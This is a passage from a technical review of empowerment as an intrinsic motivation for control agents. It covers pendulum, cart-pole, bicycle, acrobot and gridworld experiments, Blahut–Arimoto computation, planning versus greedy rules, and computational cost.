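Adding noise avoids sharp boundaries. Each sequence then leads to a range of possible outcomes instead of a single point, and the more two ranges overlap, the harder it is to tell their sequences apart. Jung and colleagues add Gaussian noise to their simulations for this reason, and interpret it as the limited precision of the agent's actions or sensor, which any physical robot would have. The modeller still has to choose how much noise to add.

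### The same push at the top and at the bottom

A rigid pendulum can rest in two positions, balanced upright or hanging straight down. For small angles and without friction, its motion near each position follows a simple equation:

$$\ddot\phi = \lambda^2\phi + u \ \text{ (upright)}, \qquad \ddot\phi = -\lambda^2\phi + u \ \text{ (hanging)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle from the resting position, $u$ is the angular acceleration from the motor, and $\lambda^2$ is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. The equations differ only in one sign because gravity pulls a tilted pole further over near the top and pulls it back near the bottom.

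If the pole starts at rest and the motor pushes steadily for a time $T$, the angle at the end is

$$\phi(T) = \frac{u}{\lambda^2}\,(\cosh\lambda T - 1) \ \text{ (upright)}, \qquad \phi(T) = \frac{u}{\lambda^2}\,(1-\cos\lambda T) \ \text{ (hanging)}$$

The table gives the two factors in brackets, with the time in seconds for a pendulum one metre long.

| $\lambda T$ | Time | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
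| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.76 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 9.07 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 26.31 | 1.65 |

At first the push has almost the same effect in both positions, because gravity has had no time to act on the tilt. Later the upright factor grows exponentially, while the hanging factor never exceeds 2. At $\lambda T = 3$, an agent that can choose the strength and direction of its push can spread the upright pole's final angles about 4.6 times as widely as the hanging pole's. If the sensor error is small and equal in both positions, and the agent can vary its push finely, the upright pose has about $\log_2 4.6$, or 2.2 bits, more empowerment.

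Two other papers give the same explanation in words. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) says that gravity helps an upright pendulum reach other states. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) observes that a weak motor can steer the pendulum to fewer states from the bottom than from the top.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) generalised this connection in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, showing analytically that empowerment and related quantities depend on how sensitive the dynamics are. They measure this sensitivity with a generalised form of Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which neighbouring paths move apart. The largest exponent is $\lambda$ for the upright pole in the equation above and zero for the hanging pole, because neighbouring swings of the hanging pole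 stay close together.

The linear equations explain why the top scores higher than the bottom, but not why the score peaks exactly at the vertical. In a linear world, changing the pole's starting tilt shifts every endpoint by the same amount, which leaves empowerment unchanged. The peak depends on effects that the equations leave out. Gravity amplifies a push less as a real pendulum tilts further from the vertical. A pole on a cart also falls flat if it tilts too far, after which every action has the same result.

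### Instability amplifies errors too

The upright pole's advantage depends on where the noise comes from. An unstable system magnifies every small difference, including those the agent did not cause. If the starting angle is uncertain by a small amount $\delta$, that uncertainty grows to $\delta\cosh\lambda T$ at the top, but at the bottom it becomes $\delta\cos\lambda T$, which is never larger than $\delta$.

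The next table compares the effect of a steady push with the uncertainty in the final angle, at $\lambda T = 3$. Figures can be compared only within a row, because each row has its own unit of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error of a fixed size | 9.07 | 1.99 |
| Unknown starting angle | 0.90 | 2.01 |
| Random pushes throughout the motion | 1.30 | 1.59 |

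The upright pole has higher empowerment over the final angle than the hanging pole when most of the uncertainty enters through the sensor at the end, too late for the dynamics to amplify it. If the only uncertainty came from the starting angle or from random pushes along the way, the hanging pole would have higher empowerment. Bins act like this sensor error because their width is the same in every state.

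### A pole on a cart

In the 2008 paper that also introduced the greedy rule with a horizon of ten, Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for a standard problem in control theory. A cart rolls along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart left or right but can't touch the pole. With $\theta$ as the pole's angle from the vertical, the pole moves according to

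$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta - m\,l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{l\left(\tfrac43 - m\cos^2\theta\right)}$$

where $g$ is gravity, $l$ is half the pole's length, $a$ is the force on the cart divided by the total mass, and $m$ is the pole's share of that mass. The cart weighs 1 kg, and the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 1 m long.

The agent has two actions, a push of 10 newtons in either direction, and must always take one of them. It holds each action for three simulation steps of 0.02 seconds, so a sequence of ten actions lasts 0.6 seconds. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, such sequences. The sensor reports only the pole's final angle, in one of 101 equal bins, each about 1.8 degrees wide, that cover the 180 degrees from flat on one side to flat on the other. With 101 possible readings, empowerment cannot exceed $\log_2 101$, or 6.66 bits.

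Small differences in the starting state can change the result, so Klyubin and colleagues placed a grid of $5^4 = 625$ starting states around each state. The grid varied the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed in steps of 0.001. They ran every sequence from each of these starting states, 640,000 runs in all, and recorded how often each sequence ended in each bin. They then used Blahut's algorithm to compute the channel capacity from these frequencies to within $10^{-4}$ bits.

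The instability amplifies the starting uncertainty in this set-up, but the resulting spread is small. In a linearised version of the cart and pole, the 625 starts spread the final angle by about 1.6 degrees, slightly less than one bin. By comparison, a steady push in one direction knocks an upright pole flat within the 0.6 seconds.

Klyubin and colleagues first varied only the starting angle, with the cart and pole at rest. Of the 1,001 angles they tried, the vertical had the highest empowerment. Empowerment fell on both sides of the vertical, with small irregularities, and dropped abruptly to zero beyond a critical angle. Past that angle, the pole ends up flat on the cart after ten actions, whatever the agent does.

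The equation gives the approximate angle of the drop to zero. For a pole at rest, the agent's force exactly cancels gravity when $\tan\theta = a/g$, at about 43 degrees. A pole that starts further over will fall, but it takes time to land, so the drop must come a little beyond 43 degrees. A fallen pole stays down because $\cos\theta$ is then zero and pushing the cart has no effect on the angle.

When the researchers also varied the pole's starting speed, the upright pose at rest no longer scored highest. Some states in which the pole leans to one side but is already swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits higher, which means the effective number of outcomes was about 5% larger. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the cart and let a motor turn the pole directly at its base, but it remained when they changed the parameters of the cart and pole.

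An experimenter can place the cart and pole in one of these better states, but no strategy lets the agent reach them in a sustained run. Klyubin and colleagues compare them to "Garden of Eden" states, which have no predecessor. The greedy rule, which chose between the two forces at every step, therefore kept the pole balanced near the vertical instead, without a reward or a target angle.

The fall is as important in this experiment as the instability. A leaning pole scores lower than a balanced one largely because more of its action sequences end with the pole flat on the cart, and those sequences all have the same outcome. The pole cannot hang below the cart, so the calculation compares a balanced pole only with leaning and fallen ones. Comparing upright and hanging poses would require a pendulum that can swing all the way round.

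### Blahut–Arimoto with random samples

Jung and colleagues ran that test, along with two harder ones, and used noise instead of bins. The table of outcome probabilities then becomes a set of probability densities, one for each sequence, and the sum over outcomes in $d(a)$ becomes an integral over several dimensions. They estimated this integral by Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces it with an average over random outcomes:

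$$d(a) \approx \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(s'_j|a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'_j|b)}$$

where $s'_1,\dots,s'_N$ are random outcomes of sequence $a$.

The method first finds where each sequence would end without noise. It then draws $N$ outcomes from a Gaussian distribution around that endpoint and calculates how likely each outcome would be under every sequence. Finally, it applies the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto updates, which can reuse the same samples each time.

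Jung and colleagues drew 200 outcomes for each sequence. This means evaluating about 3.1 million densities per state for their pendulum, which has 125 sequences, and 11.8 million for their largest problem, which has 243.

The algorithm ran with a stopping threshold of $10^{-5}$ and a limit of 150 updates. More updates would not have made the values exact, because an average over 200 samples has a random error of about one fourteenth of the standard deviation of the individual logarithms. The results are therefore approximations, even though the simulations in this part of the paper used the true dynamics.

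### Pendulum

The pendulum is 1 m long, weighs 1 kg and has a motor at its pivot that can apply a torque of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 newton-metres. Holding the pendulum horizontal would take 9.81 newton-metres, so the motor cannot lift it directly from the bottom to the top. It has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed.

Jung and colleagues used sequences of three actions, each lasting 0.2 seconds. Over these 0.6 seconds, $\lambda T$ is about 1.9. By the linear equations, the strongest torque moves an upright pendulum by about 69 degrees and a hanging one by about 38 degrees. These equations are accurate only for small angles, so the first figure is unreliable, but the ratio gives an idea of the difference. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) in every state, so the instability does not amplify it.

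The agent started at the bottom, followed the greedy rule for 20 seconds, and swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. For comparison, Jung and colleagues gave a second controller an explicit goal. It received a penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the upright position at rest, and a much smaller penalty close to it. They found its best policy by dynamic programming, which works out the total future penalty for every state. The two controllers behaved almost identically. In their 2011 talk, Jung and colleagues also showed maps of future penalty and control side by side, and the maps have the same overall shape.

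In a separate experiment, the agents had to learn the dynamics. After learning, the empowerment agent accumulated a cost of about 78 per 500-step episode, compared with about 56 for an agent that minimised the cost directly. Empowerment was therefore a good but imperfect substitute for this goal. As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, it would be a poor substitute if the goal were to hold the pendulum at some other angle.

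### Bicycle

The simulated bicycle moves forward at 10 km/h and falls over unless the rider corrects it. Its state consists of its lean, its handlebar angle, and the speed at which each is changing. The rider can shift the common centre of mass 2 cm to either side, turn the handlebars either way, or do nothing. With these five actions, there are again 125 possible sequences of three actions, each action lasting four simulation steps. Once the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees, it counts as fallen and no action has any further effect, so empowerment is zero.

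Jung and colleagues tested the greedy rule from 143 starting conditions, with leans of up to 10 degrees and leaning speeds of up to 30 degrees per second in both directions. The rule kept the bicycle up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of them. In many of the failures, no rider could have prevented the fall, because the bicycle was already leaning far to one side and tipping further that way.

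In one test, the bicycle started upright but already tipping at 20 degrees per second. It stayed up when tipping to one side but not the other. The two cases are mirror images, so exact empowerment values would have given the same result for both. Sampling error in the empowerment estimates had changed the agent's choice near the limit of what was physically possible. When Jung and colleagues repeated the calculation with more samples, the bicycle stayed up in both cases.

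### Acrobot

The acrobot resembles a gymnast on a high bar. It has two links, each 1 m long, and can bend only at the joint between them. Starting from hanging at rest, it has to swing up into a handstand and stay there, which is hard even for controllers with an explicit goal.

The agent could apply a torque of −1 or +1 at the middle joint. These two actions are enough for the swing but not for the handstand, which needs finer corrections. Jung and colleagues therefore added a third action, "balance", which calculates its torque from the current state. They designed it by linearising the acrobot's motion around the handstand and applying a standard method from control theory. With three actions, there were $3^5 = 243$ possible sequences of five actions.

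With these actions, the greedy rule swung the acrobot up and kept it in a handstand. Empowerment dipped at times on the way up but rose overall and was highest in the handstand. Near the top, the agent still chose the other two actions at some steps instead of always choosing "balance".

The acrobot result is harder to interpret than the pendulum result because the researchers supplied a "balance" action designed for the handstand. This action can't swing the acrobot up, and far from the handstand its torque hits the limit of −1 or +1, so it duplicates one of the other actions. Where that holds for a whole sequence, at most $2^5$, or 32, of the 243 sequences are different, and empowerment cannot exceed 5 bits. Near the handstand, "balance" can be a distinct action, which raises the ceiling to 7.9 bits. Some of the handstand's high score may therefore come from this action, and the published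 results do not show how much.

"Balance" also reacts to the state while a sequence is running, so the calculation includes some feedback. The pendulum and the bicycle had only fixed actions, so their results do not have this complication.

### Bodies with more joints

Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, tested empowerment on four bodies that start out hanging down. They used a linear-Gaussian channel, which treats the effect of small pushes as linear and the noise as Gaussian. The channel's capacity can be computed exactly, but the channel only approximates the real dynamics. They compared the results with those of an agent that maximises instability, measured by how fast small differences grow if later actions do not react to them.

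The table gives the average height of the tip or head over the last tenth of each run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright.

| Body | Empowerment | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double pendulum | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid fixed at the feet | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The second column supports the idea that upright poses are the most unstable. The first column shows that an agent following empowerment does not always reach an upright pose, since the double pendulum rose partway and then fell back into a less upright state.

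This does not show that the upright poses had low empowerment. Unlike the empowerment agent, the instability agent used a planner to search over whole action sequences. The linear approximation may also have contributed. Exact empowerment values for the double pendulum would help separate these explanations.

### How noise, time step and horizon change the map

The experiments above used carefully chosen settings. Jung and colleagues set the noise, time step and horizon separately for each problem by trial and error, and wrote that they had no full analysis of how the three interact.

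The linearised pendulum shows the problem with the noise. Suppose the agent can only choose between a steady push to the left and an equally strong one to the right, for a time $T$ with $\lambda T = 3$. The next table gives the agent's empowerment over the final angle in bits, with the sensor noise in units of $u/\lambda^2$.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
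| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The upright pole scores much higher than the hanging pole only at intermediate noise levels, where the noise hides the effect of a push at the bottom but not at the top. With very little noise, the agent can tell the two pushes apart in either position, so both positions score the maximum. With a lot of noise, it can hardly tell the pushes apart in either position.

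The time step sets how far ahead a given number of actions extends. In the bicycle and acrobot problems, Jung and colleagues held each action for several simulation steps, which let them look further ahead without adding action sequences but made control coarser. Salge and colleagues report that changing the time step or motor strength can leave a pendulum swinging continuously or hanging at rest instead of balancing.

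Maps by Salge and colleagues, which use another linear-Gaussian approximation, show why a stronger motor can leave the pendulum at the bottom. The upright position had high empowerment at every setting they tried. But as the motor's power increased, a second region of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, so a greedy agent that started there could stay there. They suggest that an agent with a strong motor doesn't need to leave the bottom because it can reach everything relevant from there by force, whereas an agent with a weak motor needs the help of gravity.

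The horizon has to be long enough for gravity to act. At $\lambda T = 0.5$, the same push moves the upright pole only about 4% further than the hanging one. But the horizon can also be too long, because the action sequences are open loop. In the linearised cart-pole, a difference of 0.001 radians in the starting angle would grow to about 75 radians in three seconds. The real pole would therefore have fallen long before then from nearly all of the 625 starting states, whatever fixed sequence the agent chose. The agent could choose only which side the pole lands on, giving an empowerment of about 1 bit, even though an agent that watches the pole can keep it upright indefinitely.

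## From a map of values to an agent's behaviour

A map of exact empowerment values does not determine what an agent will do. The agent also needs a rule that turns values into actions. Most experiments use the greedy rule, which compares only the states one step away. The main alternative is planning, in which the agent tries to collect as much empowerment as possible over time:

$$V(s) = E_n(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

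Here $V(s)$ is the largest discounted sum of empowerment the agent can expect from state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later values. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, a planner makes the same choices as a greedy agent, except where the greedy agent faces a tie.

Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment is not a value function like $V$, so an agent that moves towards higher empowerment need not maximise any long-run total. But such an agent needs much less knowledge. In the pendulum experiment where agents had to learn the dynamics, Jung and colleagues found that the empowerment agent only had to learn an accurate model of the states along its path, while the agent that minimised a cost function had to explore the whole state space.

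### A corridor between two junctions

Suppose a corridor one cell wide runs from a three-way junction (cell 0) to a crossroads (cell 10), and all the other arms are long. With a horizon of two steps, the values are:

| Cell | Outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (junction) | 7 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 2 to 8 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 9 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 10 (crossroads) | 9 | 3.17 |

A greedy agent in cell 2 moves to cell 1, then to the junction, and stays there because every neighbouring cell has a lower value. The crossroads has a higher value, but the agent would have to pass through lower-valued cells to reach it. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* describes, the greedy rule eventually leaves an agent at a local maximum like this one.

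Cells 3 to 7 are a plateau, where all five actions tie. If the agent picks among them at random, it wanders until it reaches cell 2 or cell 8, then follows the values to the nearer junction. From cell 5, it ends at each junction with probability 1/2. From cell 3, its chance of ending at the crossroads is only 1/6. Both junctions are five steps from cell 5, but the trip takes 24.5 steps on average because the agent wanders and three of the five actions leave it where it is.

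Other tie-breaking rules produce different behaviour. Many programs take the first of several equal options. If that is "north", the agent in cell 5 pushes against the wall forever. If it is "east" and the crossroads lies to the east, the agent walks straight there. Rounding errors can also break ties, so an agent may settle in a cell whose computed value is higher only in the last decimal place.

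A planner in cell 5 heads for the crossroads at any discount factor $\gamma$ above zero. A planner at the junction does so only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.93. On the walk, it gives up about 3.6 bits in total compared with staying at the junction, and it then gains 0.36 bits for each step it spends at the crossroads. Without discounting, it makes up this loss after ten steps there.

A longer horizon also solves the problem. At ten steps, cell $k$ of the corridor has $31+k$ outcomes, so the values rise all the way from the junction to the crossroads. Planning with two-step values gives the same result, because the sum over time includes the values of distant cells.

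An agent gets stuck at a local maximum only if it can stay in that state. Salge and colleagues observed that their greedy pendulum passed through states with lower empowerment as it swung up. It could not keep both its position and its speed, so at times every state it could reach next had lower empowerment than its current one. These forced moves later led to states with even higher empowerment. They suspect that moving systems often have this property, but consider it an open question which ones do.

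When transitions are noisy, the greedy rule averages the empowerment of the possible successor states, which assumes that the agent will know which one it has reached. If it won't know, the relevant value is the empowerment of the averaged channel, which can be much lower, as in the lamp-switch example.

### Traps within and beyond the look-ahead

An absorbing state, such as death, has zero empowerment because the agent can never leave it, so a greedy agent avoids death without needing a penalty for dying. In experiments from 2014, Salge and colleagues put such an agent in a world of movable blocks and spreading lava. It usually left in place the blocks that held back the lava, and it built a bridge across a lava stream. The agent used 15-step empowerment values but compared only states one step away, so each stage of construction had to raise empowerment by itself.

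Under the greedy rule with horizon $n$, only what can happen within $n+1$ steps affects the agent's choice. Suppose that a corridor ends at a one-way door into a large hall, and that the hall's floor collapses on the tenth step, counting the step through the door as the first. With a horizon of two, the last corridor cell has seven outcomes, three in the corridor and four in the hall. The first hall cell has nine, and cells further in have up to 13. So the greedy agent goes in, although entering means certain death. It would need a horizon of nine to stay out.

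A planner using the same two-step values stays out if $\gamma$ is above about 0.8, because it counts the zeros that follow the collapse. If $\gamma$ is lower, it enters even though it predicts the collapse, because it gives more weight to the few steps with more options that come first. Planning therefore replaces a sharp cut-off with a gradual one.

### Reward and empowerment in a 16×16 grid

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, combined planning with an external reward. Their agent maximises the discounted sum of two terms, reward with weight $\alpha$ and one-step mutual information with weight $\beta$:

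$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\alpha R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big] + \beta\, I_\pi(A;S'|s)\Big\}$$

Unlike the planner above, this agent acts according to the same distribution $\pi$ that produces the mutual information, so it has to actually use the options available to it.

To find $V$, they put a Blahut–Arimoto loop inside value iteration, which repeatedly updates every state's value until the values settle. The loop changes only in the update rule for the source, where the exponent $d(a)$ gains the term $[\alpha R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)V(s')]/\beta$, so actions gain probability if their outcomes are distinctive or lead somewhere valuable. They proved that the values are unique and that the procedure converges to them.

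Their test world was a noiseless 16-by-16 grid. The agent could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay, a goal in the lower left gave a reward of 2, and $\gamma$ was 0.95. For pure empowerment ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$), their bound guarantees values within 0.0005 nats after 222 sweeps. In practice they stopped when no value changed by more than 0.0005, which allows an error of nearly 0.01 nats, small compared with values that can approach 44 nats.

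With reward alone, values were highest near the goal and fell with distance. As the weight shifted to empowerment, the peak moved to the upper right, where the agent can reach many cells. Corners and dead ends scored low. Summing one-step values over time thus gave a map similar to the multi-step empowerment map, without using any multi-step action sequences.

In a second grid, each move worked as intended only 20% of the time, $\gamma$ was 0.6, and reaching the goal ended the episode. Under pure empowerment, the middles of two rooms and the door between them scored highest. The goal scored low because an agent has no choices after the episode ends. An agent that weighted empowerment heavily would therefore have a reason to avoid finishing its task.

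The same conflict may have limited the method in simulated robots, where neural networks replaced the exact calculation. Adding empowerment often improved early learning, but the resulting method did not consistently beat a strong one without it. Leibfried and his co-authors call this unsurprising because a reward function may favour states with low empowerment.

### Four rooms with food

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) compares a greedy empowerment agent with one that maximises the entropy of its future paths. The environment has 104 cells: four rooms of five by five cells, arranged in a square, with a one-cell opening between neighbouring rooms. Each room has food in the corner farthest from its openings. The agent has up to nine actions and can store 100 units of energy. It loses one unit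 per step and dies when it reaches zero.

For the empowerment agent, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm ran on all five-step sequences until the source distribution changed by less than $10^{-12}$, which usually took three or four iterations because the world has no noise. The agent started with 30 units of energy in the centre of a room, followed the greedy rule and broke ties at random.

| Agent | Where it spends its time |
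|---|---|
| Greedy five-step empowerment | Alternates between the middle of a room and the food |
| Path entropy | Enters all four rooms; visits every cell unless food gives little energy |
| Food and survival as reward | Mostly beside one food source |
| Random walk | Dies before covering much of the grid |

The last three agents ran for up to 50,000 steps. The reward agent chose a random action 45% of the time, a rate set so that it survived as long as the path-entropy agent. Even so, it usually did not cover the whole grid. The empowerment agent's results are a map of visited cells and a video, without percentages of time.

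Surprisingly, the agent favours the middle of a room, even though it can reach at most 47 cells in five steps from there and at least 51 from an opening. The state also includes energy, so the same cell counts as a different outcome if the agent has eaten on the way. This probably helps the middle more than the openings, because the middle is two diagonal moves from the food and the openings are five moves away.

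The greedy agent also survives because the food is close. With no food in reach, five-step empowerment is the same with 50 units of energy as with five, so it gives the agent no reason to head for food early. If the food were ten steps away, the agent would probably starve.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that empowerment produces little variety of behaviour. Their experiment supports this for the greedy rule, but not for every agent that maximises empowerment. Their path-entropy agent maximises the discounted sum of the entropies of its action choices. In the four-room grid, moves into walls are not available, so each available action leads to a different state, and the entropy of the choice equals the mutual information between action and next state. The path-entropy agent therefore solves exactly the equation of Leibfried and colleagues with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. In this grid,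 it is an empowerment agent that plans ahead and draws its actions from its source distribution.

The variety comes from rewarding the information that the agent's behaviour actually produces, and planning alone would not have created it. A planner that summed the five-step values and acted by a separate policy would still have no reason to visit low-value cells, so it would probably also move back and forth between a good cell and the food.

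Path entropy and empowerment diverge when there is noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested a version with one room where the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. There, the agent can still gain path entropy by varying its actions, but its one-step empowerment is zero.

They also object that empowerment does not add up over time, because the mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states is not the sum of the one-step values. In their counterexample, chance picks one of two states. In the first state the agent chooses between two actions at random, and in the second it always takes a third action. The whole-path value exceeds the sum by 1 bit, which is the information the action carries about which state chance picked. Directed information leaves this bit out. For an agent that observes the full state and acts on it alone, the directed information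 from its actions to the whole sequence of states equals the sum of the one-step terms. The objection therefore applies to ordinary mutual information, including the $n$-step values that the greedy agent used, but not to every measure of control.

### Goals in places with few options

A charging station at the end of a corridor has only 1.58 bits of two-step empowerment. A robot that is supposed to dock there won't do so by following the greedy rule or planning for empowerment, unless running out of power falls within its look-ahead. Salge and colleagues accept this as a clear reason not to use empowerment alone, because an agent that maximises it will not seek out a goal where empowerment is low.

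*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues for a different measure, POWER, which rates a state by how well an agent could do from there under many possible reward functions. The paper objects that empowerment can depend on whether $n$ is odd or even. For example, an agent that must go from a hub to one of two side rooms and then back has 1 bit of empowerment at the hub for odd $n$ and none for even $n$. The paper also objects that empowerment depends only on the last state, although a goal may depend on what happens on the way.

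Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the channel capacity but restrict the source. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action sequence $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Goal-directed empowerment is the largest mutual information among sources whose average $Q$ reaches a required level:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'|s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a) \ge \bar Q_s$$

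The Blahut–Arimoto update again needs one extra term, so $d(a)$ becomes $d(a) + \mu Q(s,a)$. The weight $\mu$ is zero if the ordinary source already meets the requirement, and grows as the requirement becomes stricter.

An agent that climbs this new map may not reach the goal, because the measure counts the options that are good enough, regardless of how much better some are than others. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore use a separate policy based on the sum of the immediate reward, the goal-directed empowerment of the next state and $\mu$ times the average $Q$ there. They first tried updating the policy and the values repeatedly to make them consistent, but the results oscillated, so they calculate the policy in a single pass.

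They tested it in grids where each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal, and moves slip sideways 20% of the time. In a nine-by-nine grid with a two-step horizon, $\mu=0$ reproduced the greedy empowerment agent. With $\mu=0.25$, the agent always reached the goal but went through high-empowerment cells where it could. With $\mu=128$, it followed the optimal route, and goal-directed empowerment fell to almost zero in most cells because hardly any other action sequences were good enough.

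Intermediate weights can also produce an agent that does neither job well. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. With $\mu=0.03$, the agent stopped at the entrance. With $\mu=0.04$, it stopped one cell further in. It did not reach the goal from every cell until $\mu$ was raised to $0.17$.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani defend such hesitation as preparation for a change of goal. To test this, they moved the goal to a random cell after five to eight steps and ran 10,000 simulations. The empowerment-weighted agent, which had taken a longer route around a tunnel, did about as well as the optimal agent after the change, or slightly better. But they counted reward only after the goal moved, so the result doesn't show how much reward the detour would have lost if the goal had not moved.

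The benefit was clearer when there were two goals, one behind cells with a small extra penalty and the other behind slippery cells. At $\mu=10.2$ the agent crossed the slippery cells, as an agent maximising reward would. At $\mu=6.7$ it accepted the penalty to keep control of its movements. In both cases it stayed on the route shared by both goals until it had to choose. The useful values of $\mu$ were about a hundred times larger here than at the tunnel, so a weight that works in one task gives little guidance for another.

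## Why the number of action sequences limits the method

With $|A|$ actions and a horizon of $n$, the channel table has $|A|^n$ rows, one for each action sequence, and a column for each of the $|S|$ possible outcomes. Every Blahut–Arimoto update goes through the whole table.

### What one more step costs

The next table shows the memory and time needed for five actions and 100 outcomes, at 8 bytes per entry. The last column assumes a program that processes a billion entries per second.

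| Horizon | Action sequences | Memory | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 2.5 MB | 0.0003 seconds |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 7.8 GB | 1 second |
| 15 | 30.5 billion | 24 TB | 51 minutes |

Each update needs two passes over the action sequences, one to compute the outcome distribution and one to compute $d(a)$. For a map of 100 states with 100 updates per state, the calculation takes about five and a half hours at $n=10$ and almost two years at $n=15$.

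A faster computer extends the horizon only slightly. Making it 1,000 times as fast adds about four steps when there are five actions, and ten when there are two, as in the cart-pole problem.

Time and memory grow even faster when outcomes are continuous. Jung and colleagues evaluate each sampled outcome under every sequence, so both grow with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, each extra step multiplies both by 25. At five steps instead of three, their pendulum would need about 2 billion densities per state, or 15.6 GB, twice the size of the discrete table at ten steps.

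Memory is easier to save than time. If the algorithm starts from the uniform source, its updates multiply together into a single formula for the source after $k$ updates:

$$p_k(a) \propto \exp\Big(-k\,H(S'|A=a) - \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\,L_k(s')\Big), \qquad L_k(s') = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\ln r_j(s')$$

Here $r_j$ is the outcome distribution after $j$ updates, and the entropy is in nats. The program only has to store $L_k$, one number per outcome, and can rebuild each row as needed. If it works through the sequences as a tree, so that sequences with the same beginning share calculations, each pass takes about $1.25 \times 5^n$ one-step calculations. At $n=15$ the program no longer needs the 24 TB table, but it still has to visit 30.5 billion sequences in every pass.

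### Merging states in a world without noise

*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that even without noise, an agent with five options per step has $5^n$ sequences of $n$ steps to evaluate. A program can avoid following each one separately by merging sequences that reach the same state, because what happens next depends only on that state and the later actions.

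The program starts with the set containing only the starting state. At each step, it applies every action to every state in the set and collects the results in a new set, without duplicates. After $n$ steps, it counts the different sensor readings. This takes at most $n|A|$ one-step calculations for each state in the world. On an open grid with five actions and $n=15$, the program makes 11,275 one-step calculations and finds all 481 reachable cells.

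The program must merge action sequences by the full state they reach, even if the sensor measures only part of it. In the block world of Salge and colleagues, the outcome is the agent's location, but the agent can also pick up and place blocks. Two sequences may leave it in the same cell with the blocks arranged differently, so it can climb to different places afterwards. Their smallest world has only 72 locations, but each can be empty or filled, so the number of possible arrangements is enormous. The set of reachable states in such a world can grow exponentially, even though there are at most 72 outcomes.

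### Why noise prevents most merging

With noise, a sequence of $k$ actions leads to a probability distribution over states. A program can safely merge two beginnings if they lead to the same distribution. But a world with 100 states has infinitely many possible distributions, so all $5^k$ beginnings may lead to different ones.

Some other measures avoid this growth because they are sums over time. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* uses value iteration to compute two of them, path entropy and expected free energy (a score that combines preferred outcomes with the value of information). For expected free energy, this replaces a tree search whose computing time grows exponentially with depth with a calculation whose time grows linearly. Empowerment can't be computed this way, because an $n$-step capacity is the maximum of one mutual information over whole sequences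 and is not, in general, a sum of one-step values.

### Sequences that can be left out

Some rows of the table can go without any change in capacity. Suppose that the row of sequence $c$ is a mixture of other rows:

$$p(s'|c) = \sum_i w_i\,p(s'|a_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If a source uses $c$, transferring the probability of $c$ to the sequences $a_i$ in the proportions $w_i$ leaves the outcome distribution, and therefore $H(S')$, unchanged. The conditional entropy $H(S'|A)$ cannot rise, because the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. The mutual information therefore does not fall, and the capacity is the same without $c$. Identical rows are the special case in which one weight is 1.

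In the three-state world with actions A and D, the optimal two-step source from state 1 gives zero probability to the sequence (A, D). A program could have dropped this sequence in advance, because its row is exactly 0.9 times the row for (D, A) plus 0.1 times the row for (D, D).

A program can apply this test to partial sequences. If the state distribution after one partial sequence is a mixture of the distributions after others, it remains a mixture when the same actions are added to all of them, so the program can drop that partial sequence. In the three-state world, this leaves only three useful sequences at every horizon of two or more steps: A at every step, D followed by A at every later step, and any one sequence that always ends in state 3. At five steps, this reduces 32 sequences to 3.

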